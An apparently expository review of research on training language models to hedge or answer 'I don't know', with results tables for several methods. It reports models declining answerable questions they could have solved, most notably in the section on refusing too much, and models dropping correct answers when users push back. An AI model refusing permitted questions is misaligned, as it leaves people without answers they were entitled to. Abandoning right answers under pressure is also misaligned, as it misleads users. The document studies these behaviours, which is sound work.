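### Adding words of doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the early methods. The model answers every question in a training set once, and a program compares its answers with the right ones. Fine-tuning then shows the model each question with the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if not. A variant pairs each question the model got wrong with a refusal instead of the right answer.

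The sorting is crude because one lucky guess is enough for the label "sure", and a model that knows nothing will guess about a quarter of the answers correctly on a test with four options. The training text also puts "I am unsure" after correct answers that the model didn't know, whereas in use the phrase will mostly follow wrong answers.

After R-Tuning, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused to answer 97% of unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, compared with 12% after ordinary fine-tuning and 28% with no fine-tuning. In both comparison cases, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to refuse. The result is not decisive on its own, because a model that refused every question would score 100% on unanswerable ones.

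The results on answerable questions are more informative. The original model was also accurate on the questions that the R-Tuned model answered, so the higher accuracy came at least partly from the R-Tuned model declining questions it was likely to get wrong. To measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues rank the answers by confidence, compute the accuracy above each cut-off and average the results. On unfamiliar subjects from one question set, R-Tuning raised this score from 64 to 77 in the 13-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 78 to 75 in the 7-billion-parameter one. The score also rises when a model gets more answers right overall, so a higher score doesn't always mean that confidence separates right from wrong answers better.

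R-Tuning has only two levels of doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses nine, based on how consistent the model's own answers are, so the method doesn't require correct answers to the questions. The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, draws ten answers to each question and computes, for each one, the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. An answer compatible with six of the nine (67%) gets the hedge "likely", and one compatible with three gets "somewhat doubtful". Another language model works the hedge into the sentence, and all ten hedged answers go into the training data. The model should therefore keep its original spread of answers and learn only to add hedges that reflect it.

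The researchers trained three open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset that leans towards obscure facts. They scored faithfulness by the gap between how certain a reply sounds and how often the model's other answers agree with it. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the agreement. These are the results for OLMo 2 13B.

| Question set | Faithfulness before training | Faithfulness when asked to hedge | Faithfulness after training | Right answers before → after (%) |
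|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6 → 21.9 |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7 → 41.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1 → 65.7 |

The gain carried over to two question sets that the model had not trained on, and asking for hedges in the prompt achieved much less than training. The number of wrong answers rose slightly, so the whole benefit came from flagging them. On PopQA, about 2% of the trained model's replies used "certain" and another 1% fell outside the list of hedges, so at most about 3% of the questions can have received a wrong answer without a hedge. Before training, the model got 76% wrong and mostly wrote no hedge.

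But the trained model also hedged at least 19 of the 22 answers it got right per 100 questions, and more than half of its replies used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reply such as "It is impossible that this person directed the film" is a confident denial, and it is false if the person did direct the film. The accuracy check would still count that reply as right, because it only tests whether the correct name appears in the text. A developer could avoid the problem by replacing the lowest confidence levels with "I don't know".

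The method also can't tell whether an answer is true when the samples agree on it. If all ten samples name the same wrong director, it labels each of them "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that accuracy should come from earlier training. The method can therefore flag silent errors that vary between samples, but not those the model makes every time.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

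Reinforcement learning can reward a model more for declining than for answering wrongly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give a right answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points and a wrong answer −λ. They call this reinforced hesitation. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for grading benchmarks, but here it is used for training. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10.

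The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty and tested each copy on 2,538 difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts per problem. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but right answers also fell, to 63%, because the model declined about a third of the time.

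On logic puzzles, a smaller model separated hard from easy questions more sharply. It got about 15% wrong without a penalty and less than 2% wrong with penalties from 1 to 5, where it declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Stopping at step 80 would have wrongly suggested that this penalty teaches the model to decline nearly everything. With a penalty of 20, the model did end up declining everything.

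### Questions with no answer

A model can also lack an answer because none exists, or because the prompt leaves out something it needs. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) train for this case in *Abstain-R1*. One of their examples defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. They first fine-tune on 4,600 worked examples, then use reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

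For an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and naming what is missing earns 0.7 more. Inventing an answer earns nothing. For an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. (A point for correct formatting is available in every case and doesn't affect the choice.)

Let u be the chance that the question has no answer, and p the chance of getting it right if it has one. Declining, with a correct explanation, earns u − (1 − u) on average, and answering earns p(1 − u). Declining is better when

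u > (1 + p)/(2 + p)

which is 1/2 for a model with no idea of the answer and 2/3 for one that would certainly get it right. If the model is sure that an answer exists, u is zero and it should always guess, however little it knows. So this reward teaches a model to notice missing information. It does not teach a model to admit that it never learned a birthday, which is the job of reinforced hesitation.

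Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B in different ways and tested each version on their own set of about 2,900 questions. The table shows the results in percent.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
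| Trained, declining an answerable question costs nothing | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Trained, it costs 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Trained, it costs 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

Abstain-R1 raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer from 9% to 68%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, declined 52% of them. However, five examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's share to 59%, so the rise from 9% slightly overstates the benefit of training. The gain was much smaller on other tests, from 82% to 91% on SelfAware and from 30% to 40% on a multiple-choice set.

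Training improved the model's explanations more than its refusals. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined and correctly identified the missing information rose from 0.6% to 55%, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. In a long conversation, "you haven't told me the value of y" is more useful than "I don't know" because the user can supply the value in the next turn.

### Answering less or choosing better?

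Any model can give fewer wrong answers by declining questions at random. To find out how much of a trained model's drop in errors comes from choosing well which questions to decline, we can compare it with the original model declining the same share at random. If the original model gets 11.4% of all questions wrong, declining a random third would lower that to about 7.6%, but it would also remove about a third of the right answers.

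The table makes this comparison at equal coverage for the two maths models and for Abstain-R1 on answerable questions, and adds GPT-4o, which had no special training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining. All figures except those in the last column are per 100 questions, calculated from the three studies' results. "Before" means the same model trained without a penalty, the same model trained without unanswerable questions, or GPT-4o without the fifth option. The last column gives Zong and colleagues' targeting score, which runs from 0 for random refusals to 1 for perfect targeting.

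| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers, before → after | Wrong answers if it declined at random | Right answers lost | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 1 | 94 | 11.4 → 6.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 10 | 66 | 11.4 → 2.8 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 0.47 |
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions | 80 | 32.0 → 22.4 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 43 | 36.3 → 13.4 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 0.10 |

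With λ = 1, nearly all of the fall in errors comes from better selection of which questions to decline. The model removed about five wrong answers per 100, while declining at random would have removed only 0.7. With λ = 10, selection accounts for a little more than half of the fall. GPT-4o shows the largest fall in errors but the worst selection. Declining at random would have removed 20.5 of the 22.9 errors it avoided, and it lost more than half of its right answers.

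The comparison is rough because training can change what a model can solve as well as what it declines, and the two effects can't be separated from totals alone, without the forced guesses that Zong and colleagues used. The questions also differ in difficulty from row to row. Still, the gap between 0.44 and 0.10 is large, and it shows why a fall in wrong answers is weak evidence on its own.

### Do these models refuse too much?

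Some models trained to decline refuse questions they could have answered, which is the usual objection to this training. Abstain-R1 declined a fifth of the answerable questions, though the untrained model already declined almost as many. Compared with a version trained without unanswerable questions, it gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also ten fewer right ones. Without a penalty for wrongly declining, the model declined 36% of answerable questions, so the reward was responsible for much of the unnecessary declining, and adding a penalty removed nearly half of it.

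Reinforced hesitation with λ = 1 is the best counterexample, losing one right answer for every five errors it avoids. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 10 avoids another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses another 25 right ones, or about seven for each error avoided. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the λ = 1 model scores 81 points per 100 questions and the λ = 10 model scores 60. If a wrong answer loses ten points, they score 25 and 35, and the model trained with no penalty scores −25. The λ = 10 model may therefore be better for questions about medical doses, but it is needlessly cautious for a pub quiz.

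People who get "I don't know" can ask again, which recovers some of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues simulated this on the logic puzzles with the λ = 1 model, sending the same prompt up to 64 times until it gave an answer. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong or malformed replies rose from about 3% to 7%. Roughly 80% of the recovered answers were right, compared with about 96% of the answers given on the first try. A user who keeps asking therefore gets a less reliable answer, with no sign that it is less reliable. However, each retry started from a clean prompt, while in a chat the earlier refusal would still be in the context.

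### Does the model decline because it is unsure?

An "I don't know" could come from the model's estimate of its chance of being right, or from a habit such as declining whenever a question mentions an obscure award. Kumaran and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They measured GPT-4o's internal confidence from its token probabilities on a version of each question without the option to decline, so that option could not influence the measurement. They then used this confidence to predict which questions the model would decline.

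A 10-point rise in confidence cut the chance of declining by about 12 points. GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Question difficulty, the availability of related text and the wording of the question each had roughly a tenth of the effect that confidence had. Confidence was therefore by far the best predictor of declining, but not a strong one, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 (1 would be a perfect fit). Much of why GPT-4o declined remains unexplained, which fits its low targeting score.

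The same researchers intervened in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its hidden states separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the hidden states on 500 other questions should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make it act less confident. The model refused 28% of the questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

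That is a large causal effect, but part of it may be circular. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to decline. A direction built from that gap contains some tendency to decline as well as some confidence in the answer, so adding it would be expected to change how often the model declines. Gemma's refusals did depend on its confidence, but its confidence wasn't a good guide to whether it was right, since accuracy among the answers fell only from 59% to 54% as the share of questions answered rose from 34% to 93%.

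Training can produce refusals that depend even less on what the model itself knows. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer trivia questions only when its recalibrated P(True), its estimate of the probability that its own answer is true, was high enough. The trained model chose which questions to answer better than a policy based on surface features of the questions, but no better than a copy trained on another model's confidence or a policy based on how often other models got each question right. Moon concludes that OLMo had learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it didn't know. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on its own confidence worked better than training on another model's.

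A question's general difficulty is different from a particular model's chance of getting it wrong, and the difference matters most on topics where the model's accuracy is unusually low or high. A model that hedges according to general difficulty will flag many of its errors about obscure films but miss an easy fact that it happens to get wrong.

### Following a stated threshold

Kumaran and colleagues found that a prompt such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" can partly set the confidence level below which a model declines. GPT-4o declined more as the stated threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases and choose the one that made Gemma decline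 most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording for the scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", refusals rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased refusals, but it lowered them by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by less than one point with it.

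Some models also declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of the chance of being right. This happened on 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the model. Supplying the estimate didn't help much. When Moon showed the models their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it.

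These findings are compatible with confidence playing a role. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but more than 80% of those answers were right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. Selecting the same number of answers by P(True) gave no clear improvement. So the models picked questions they were likely to get right, but their cut-off for answering depended on the prompt's phrasing, not the number in it. Moon's largest model had 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which is much larger, responded to both the phrasing and the number, so the results may not hold for today's commercial models.

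That one line greatly reduced the number of right answers. At a threshold of 50%, the models gave about six right answers and one wrong one per 100 questions. A program that released the model's answer only if its recalibrated P(True) was above 50% would have given users about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones. The program scored much higher under the rule for that threshold, which subtracts one point for an error. But after calibration on TriviaQA, it scored worse on PopQA at a threshold of 75% than it would have by declining every question. Zong and colleagues also got mixed results when they compared the two approaches with the same share of questions answered. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of answers were wrong when the program released those with the highest stated confidence, and 36% were wrong when a prompt let the model decide which questions to answer. The prompt did better with Llama 3 8B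 and a small Gemini model.

Training one model to obey any threshold has not fully worked. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a maths model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its refusal rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across separate models trained for each penalty. Moon trained OLMo on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of the questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on and at which it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds removed most of this inconsistency.

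More worryingly for conversations, a harmless instruction made Moon's trained model stop declining most questions. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered about 1% of the questions, but it answered 93% to 94% when "Keep your reply to a few words." came before the question. The version trained on four thresholds failed in the same way. Such instructions are common, and users often give them once, at the start of a conversation. If other training is equally brittle, a request for brevity in turn 2 could stop a model from declining questions for the rest of the chat, though Moon tested only single prompts and one training recipe.

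### Readers have to notice the hedge

A flagged error does less harm than a silent one only if the reader reacts to the flag. The training studies use programs and language models to score replies, and don't measure what people do after reading them. Eikema and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 for the view that hedges help people judge how far to trust an answer, but they don't test this with their own model's replies. They choose their hedges from a review of how people translate phrases such as "likely" into probabilities, which makes it more plausible that readers will understand each phrase as intended.

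Readers can understand a hedge and still not check the answer. On PopQA, the trained model qualified about 97% of its replies, so readers can't treat every hedge as a warning and have to notice the difference between "likely" and "somewhat doubtful" each time. A refusal doesn't depend on this attention because it leaves no wrong answer to act on. If readers overlook half of the hedges, 20 flagged errors do as much damage as 10 silent ones.

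## What happens when the training uses multi-turn conversations?

To hedge or decline at the right moments, a model has to recognize which questions it is likely to get wrong. Training on single questions teaches it to use whatever predicts errors in those prompts, such as an obscure name or a missing paragraph. These cues may be less useful late in a conversation, where some errors have other causes, such as overlooking a budget the user gave in turn 3. The conversation history also contains material that the training prompts lacked, including the user's objections and the model's earlier answers.

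A model can therefore keep everything it learned and still flag a smaller share of its errors. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 short questions wrong and flags 10 of those errors. Late in a conversation, it makes the same 20 errors and still flags 10, but it makes another 15 by overlooking facts in the history. If it flags only 4 of those 15 because they lack the cues it learned, the share it flags falls from 50% to 40%, and 21 errors are silent. Stated probabilities can fail in the same way. If answers of a certain kind were right 80% of the time in training but only 65% of the time in long conversations, a model that still writes "80%" is overconfident by 15 points.

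### Short prompts and fragile cues

The training prompts are short. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), prompts that include source passages have at most 3,072 tokens. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), the limit is 1,400 characters, or roughly 230 words. Tests of transfer usually change the subject of the questions, not the length of the context. In *CalibraRL* (2026), for example, researchers trained a separate model on each of three question sets and tested each model on all three.

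A model can also learn to decline questions based on a cue its trainers didn't intend. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to decline only when the prompt told it to. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They did not test whether the instruction still works after 40 turns.

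The internal signals that a model may learn to put into words can also become less accurate after a single turn. Tran's hidden-state readout for Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.12 at the first turn and 0.26 after the user argued for a wrong answer, on questions that were not used to fit the readout.

Length alone can change how often a model refuses to answer. Eliav found that refusals rose near the context limit, but in Claude Haiku the rise began much earlier. The model refused none of the questions with false premises at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Gemini Flash refused only 4% at 128,000. A developer who measured refusals only on short prompts would not have predicted this difference.

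### A test on longer contexts, without a conversation

A search of recent preprints found no test of an uncertainty-trained model late in a long conversation, though one may exist. The closest test found, in *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026), uses single questions about documents. *Compression-Aware Abstention* studied systems that save memory by discarding parts of the context before the model replies. If the discarded part contained the answer, the remaining text still looks relevant, and the model tends to invent an answer. For example, the untrained model was asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and it answered "Kevin Smith" when the name Mike Medavoy had been deleted.

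The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,600 examples, training it to give the right answer when the evidence was still in the context and a fixed refusal when it was not. On 366 test examples without the evidence, confident wrong answers fell from 232 to 7 (a fabrication rate of 63% before and 2% after). They also tested contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, four times the longest in training, and the model's hallucination rate was 36 to 43 percentage points lower at every length. This suggests that a model trained to refuse on short contexts can keep doing so on contexts that are at least moderately longer.

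The fall from 232 to 7 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test examples had lost their evidence. A rule that declines whenever less than 80% of the text survives, without reading any of it, would respond correctly in 93% of all test cases, compared with 84% to 86% for the trained versions. The 48 examples with half the text deleted are a better test, since 22 of them still contained the evidence. On these, the best trained version responded correctly to 69%, the rule to 54% and the untrained model to 44%. The untrained model also reached 54% when its prompt allowed it to decline, and the sample is too small to tell whether the difference from 69% is real. Training had a clearer advantage when 80% of the text was kept. With that prompt, the untrained model declined 49% of the questions it had the evidence to answer, while the best trained version declined 10%.

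The benefit of training was partly specific to how the text had been deleted. A version trained on deletions by one compression program improved its correct responses by 53 points with that program but only 21 with another. In 89 examples, it correctly declined after the first program's deletions but hallucinated after the second's. Training on deletions by several programs, including the second, raised the gain with the second to 53 points. If conversations work the same way, a developer who wants a model to express uncertainty at turn 40 should include long conversations in its training.

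### Rewarding "Abstain"

*Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation* (Ming Li, 2025, not the Li of ConfTuner) introduces RLAAR, the most direct attempt to train abstention over several turns. This reinforcement learning method targets the early guessing that Laban and colleagues described.

Li divides maths and coding problems into pieces and gives the model one piece per turn. The model replies each time, and its replies stay in the conversation history. In about 90% of the multi-turn training conversations, all the pieces arrive, and the last reply gets a reward of 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. In the other 10%, the conversation stops early, and the last reply gets a reward of 1 only if it contains the exact word "Abstain". Earlier replies aren't rewarded, but a bad guess at turn 2 can lead to a last reply that gets no reward.

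In one example, the user asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes and gives the details over later turns. An untrained model replies at once, "Let's assume Steve wants to grow 10 cherry tomato plants", and gives 10 as the answer. After the last detail, it still answers 10. The trained model replies "Abstain" to the early messages, then uses the details to calculate the right answer, 21.

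The reward encourages the model to judge whether anything is missing. Let u be the chance that the task is incomplete, and p the chance of solving it if it is complete. "Abstain" earns u on average and an answer earns p(1 − u), so abstaining is better when

u > p/(1 + p)

The threshold is 1/2 for a task that the model would certainly solve if it were complete. If the model knows that the task is complete, u is zero and "Abstain" earns nothing, even if the model has almost no chance of solving it. Like Abstain-R1's reward, this reward trains a model to notice missing information, not to admit that it doesn't know a fact.

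Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model rarely reaches a right answer and so rarely earns a reward. Li therefore uses a curriculum that starts with complete problems in a single prompt. The average reward at this stage serves as a baseline. Training then uses problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five, moving on each time the average reward reaches 80% of the baseline. In the final stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

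### What the two headline figures measure

For Qwen3-8B, Li reports an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1% in one score and from 33.5% to 73.4% in another. The first is a ratio:

accuracy when the pieces arrive one by one / accuracy when they arrive together

The score measures how much of its ability a model keeps in conversation, not how often it is right. OLMo 2, for example, solves only 16% of the coding problems when it gets all the information at once and 14% in conversation, so it scores 88%.

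The second score is the share of deliberately incomplete tasks for which the model points out that it can't solve the task yet. GPT-4o judges this, so the model doesn't have to write the exact word "Abstain". The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-8B before and after training. The averages in the first two columns are calculated from Li's results.

| Task | Solved, all pieces at once | Solved, one piece per turn | Ratio | Declined when pieces were missing |
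|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 | 82.4 → 94.3 | 39.1 → 80.8 |
| Coding | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 58.3 → 70.9 | 28.9 → 72.3 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 60.6 → 81.4 | 31.1 → 69.7 |
| Actions (calls to software tools) | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 53.7 | 34.7 → 69.7 |
| Average | 80.9 → 81.4 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 62.6 → 75.1 | 33.5 → 73.4 |

Failures on complete tasks in conversation fell from about 49 per 100 to about 39. The model got better at handling conversation, since its accuracy barely changed when it was given all the pieces of a task at once. Needless abstentions count as failures, so the drop already accounts for any that the training caused.

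Abstention also transferred to database queries and software tools, which were not in the training data. Accuracy transferred well to database queries but hardly to tools, where the model still solved only about half of the tasks in conversation. After training, even Qwen3-1.7B declined 68% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much larger models from 2025. But Qwen3-1.7B was trained on incomplete tasks, and there is no sign that the larger models were.

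The trained Qwen3-8B still failed to decline about a quarter of the incomplete tasks. Not all of those replies are silent errors. A reply such as "Let's assume Steve wants to grow 10 plants" gives the user some warning because it states the guess. Li doesn't give separate counts for replies that state their assumptions and replies that hide them.

### How many incomplete tasks to include

Li repeated the training of Qwen3-1.7B with different shares of incomplete tasks.

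| Share of incomplete tasks in training | Ratio (%) | Declined when pieces were missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When the training data had no incomplete tasks, multi-turn training made the model better at solving tasks but less likely to notice missing information. Multi-turn training alone can therefore weaken abstention. Adding 10% incomplete tasks improved both scores. This supports the idea that abstaining early in a conversation prevents later errors by keeping a wrong guess out of the history, though Li did not test that mechanism separately.

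When more than 20% of the training tasks were incomplete, the model started to abstain on tasks it could have solved. This is because a model that can't tell complete tasks from incomplete ones earns the most reward by abstaining whenever p < m/(1 − m), where p is its chance of solving a complete task and m is the share of tasks that are incomplete. At m = 10%, it should abstain only if p is below 11%. At m = 50%, it should abstain unless it is certain to solve a complete task. The developer of a real product wouldn't know in advance what share of users' messages will be incomplete, so they would have to choose m by trial and error.

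The curriculum also made a difference. Without it, the ratio reached 63.2% and the abstention score 57.8%, compared with 71.9% and 68.4% with the default. Requiring 90% of the baseline reward gave similar results to 80% but took 470 training steps instead of 90 to reach the final stage. At 60%, the model reached it in 40 steps, but the ratio fell to 40.9%, well below the untrained model's 58.8%. Li attributes this to the model moving on before it had learned anything, which doesn't fully explain why a rushed curriculum did so much worse than none. Li gives one result per setting and no error margins, so small differences may be noise.

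### Rewarding questions and hedges

ICPO (Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization) rewards a wider range of cautious replies. An illocution is what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asking or promising. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026, *ICPO*) used another language model to remove one or two conditions from maths problems, making them unsolvable as written. For these problems, a reply earns 1 if it asks for clarification, raises a question, discusses the problem, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer. For complete problems, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

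The training prompts are single messages, but the test conversations give the conditions of a maths problem gradually. The ICPO results are therefore some evidence that caution learned on single prompts can carry over to later turns, at least when the problem is missing information. In these conversations, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's final answers was 35.4% before training, 47.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.4% after ICPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 17.0%, 26.1% and 32.8%. Accuracy on ordinary maths tests was about the same after both kinds of training.

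ICPO raised accuracy by about 26% and 17% over ordinary reinforcement learning, or 7 and 8 percentage points. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the average of about 75% that Wang and colleagues report for this comparison. Their results show an average gain of that size only over the untrained models, where accuracy rose by 93% and 56%.

They also report that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models overconfident in conversation. When the first message was ambiguous, models trained this way attempted an answer more often than before, because ordinary training rewards only right answers and never requests for clarification. ICPO instead increased the share of replies that did not attempt an answer by 93%. Li's training with no incomplete tasks had an effect on abstention similar to ordinary training's. But ordinary training also raised the accuracy of the final answers by 9 to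 12 points, so it reduced errors at the end of the conversation.

Across the Qwen2.5 models that Wang and colleagues studied, final accuracy was higher in conversations where the model made its first attempt at an answer later. This is only a correlation, and a model may answer late because it understands the problem well enough to see what is missing.

Another possible explanation for ICPO's success is that it keeps the model's replies varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes them more uniform, which could make it harder for a model to abandon a bad start. To test this, the researchers tried four other methods of preserving variety with the 7B model, which scored between 47.7% and 51.6%. ICPO scored 55.4%, which suggests that rewarding caution helps in ways other than preserving variety.

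ICPO rewards a vague clarifying question, such as "Could you tell me more?", as much as a request for the one missing number, whereas Abstain-R1 gives extra reward for naming what is missing. ICPO also gives the full reward for hedging, but only on problems with missing conditions. It does not reward hedging on complete questions that the model finds hard, which is where most silent factual errors occur on tests such as SimpleQA.

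### Calibration after the user objects

The closest experiment on factual questions doesn't retrain the language model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a model answers a trivia, science or web-search question in one to four words. The user then tries to get the model to change its answer with messages such as "Are you certain about that?" or "Most people would disagree with this." This continues for up to five turns, ending early if the model changes its answer.

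The researchers measure calibration separately at each turn. Their metric, ECE@T, is the ordinary calibration error computed only over the replies at turn T. If all second replies had 80% confidence and 55% were right, ECE@2 would be 25 points.

They first measured confidence by the likelihood of the answer's tokens. After one persuasive message, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 20 points on TriviaQA, 14 on SciQ and 10 on Natural Questions. The model became overconfident, and it gave up right answers much more often than it corrected wrong ones. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

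To correct this, the researchers built MTCal, a small two-layer neural network that reads the language model's hidden states and outputs a probability that the answer is right. They sort the training replies at each turn into groups by token likelihood and calculate each group's accuracy. The network learns to output that accuracy, by minimizing the average of

(accuracy of the group at turn t − output)²

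If replies with a likelihood between 80% and 90% are right 70% of the time at turn 1 but 40% at turn 2, those percentages are the targets for such replies at each turn. The table shows calibration error in points for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the first persuasive message.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 6 → 26 | 7 → 22 | 24 → 35 |
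| Stated confidence | 22 → 42 | 15 → 32 | 42 → 51 |
| P(True) | 23 → 32 | 18 → 22 | 33 → 44 |
| Small network, all turns pooled | 7 → 21 | 6 → 16 | 7 → 12 |
| MTCal | 5 → 2 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 |

The fourth row shows a version of the network trained to be calibrated over all turns pooled. Its error on TriviaQA was 8 points across all turns, but 21 points at turn 2. An average over whole conversations can hide poor calibration at a particular turn, so late turns should be measured separately. MTCal's error stayed between 2 and 8 points at each of five turns on TriviaQA for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. A network trained on TriviaQA also worked almost as well on the other two question sets.

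MTCal and Tran's readout both use the final-layer hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, and both were tested with persuasion on TriviaQA. The error of Tran's readout, which was fitted only to first-turn answers, rose from 12 to 26 points, while the error of MTCal, which was also trained on later turns, fell from 8 to 3. The two studies use different messages and answer formats, which may contribute to the gap. But it seems that the hidden states still contain useful information about correctness after an objection, and that a calibrator has to be trained to read it differently than in the first turn.

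The same two studies found opposite changes in the calibration of stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 44 to 58 points in the MTCal experiment and fell from 50 to 38 in Tran's. The lower error in Tran's experiment was not an improvement. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, and its average stated confidence was still about 30 points below its accuracy.

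MTCal may itself depend on whether the model keeps its answer, a cue that works only in this kind of conversation. In one example, the model answers "Henry IV" three times while the user objects, and MTCal's confidence rises from 65% to 75%. When the model switches to "Henry of Grosmont", the confidence falls to 44%. Henry IV is the correct answer, so the confidence moves in the right direction. But the users in this experiment always object, and the alternatives they suggest are normally wrong, so an answer the model keeps is more likely to be correct. Real users are sometimes right, and in Tran's experiment Qwen usually accepted their corrections. The researchers didn't test MTCal on corrections like these, and it might give the corrected answers too little confidence.

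### Using confidence to choose the answer

MTCal alone doesn't change the model's replies. "Henry of Grosmont" appears in the chat without a hedge, and it remains a silent error unless the application displays the 44% or acts on it. The researchers therefore also designed ConfChat, which uses MTCal's output while the model writes. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each one:

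score = 0.4 × the model's probability + 0.6 × MTCal's confidence

If the model gives one name a probability of 50% and MTCal gives it a confidence of 30%, its score is 0.38. A second name with a probability of 30% and a confidence of 60% scores 0.48, so ConfChat picks it. From the second turn on, ConfChat also scores the candidates using only the original question and adds these first-turn scores to the current ones. This favors answers that scored well before the user objected.

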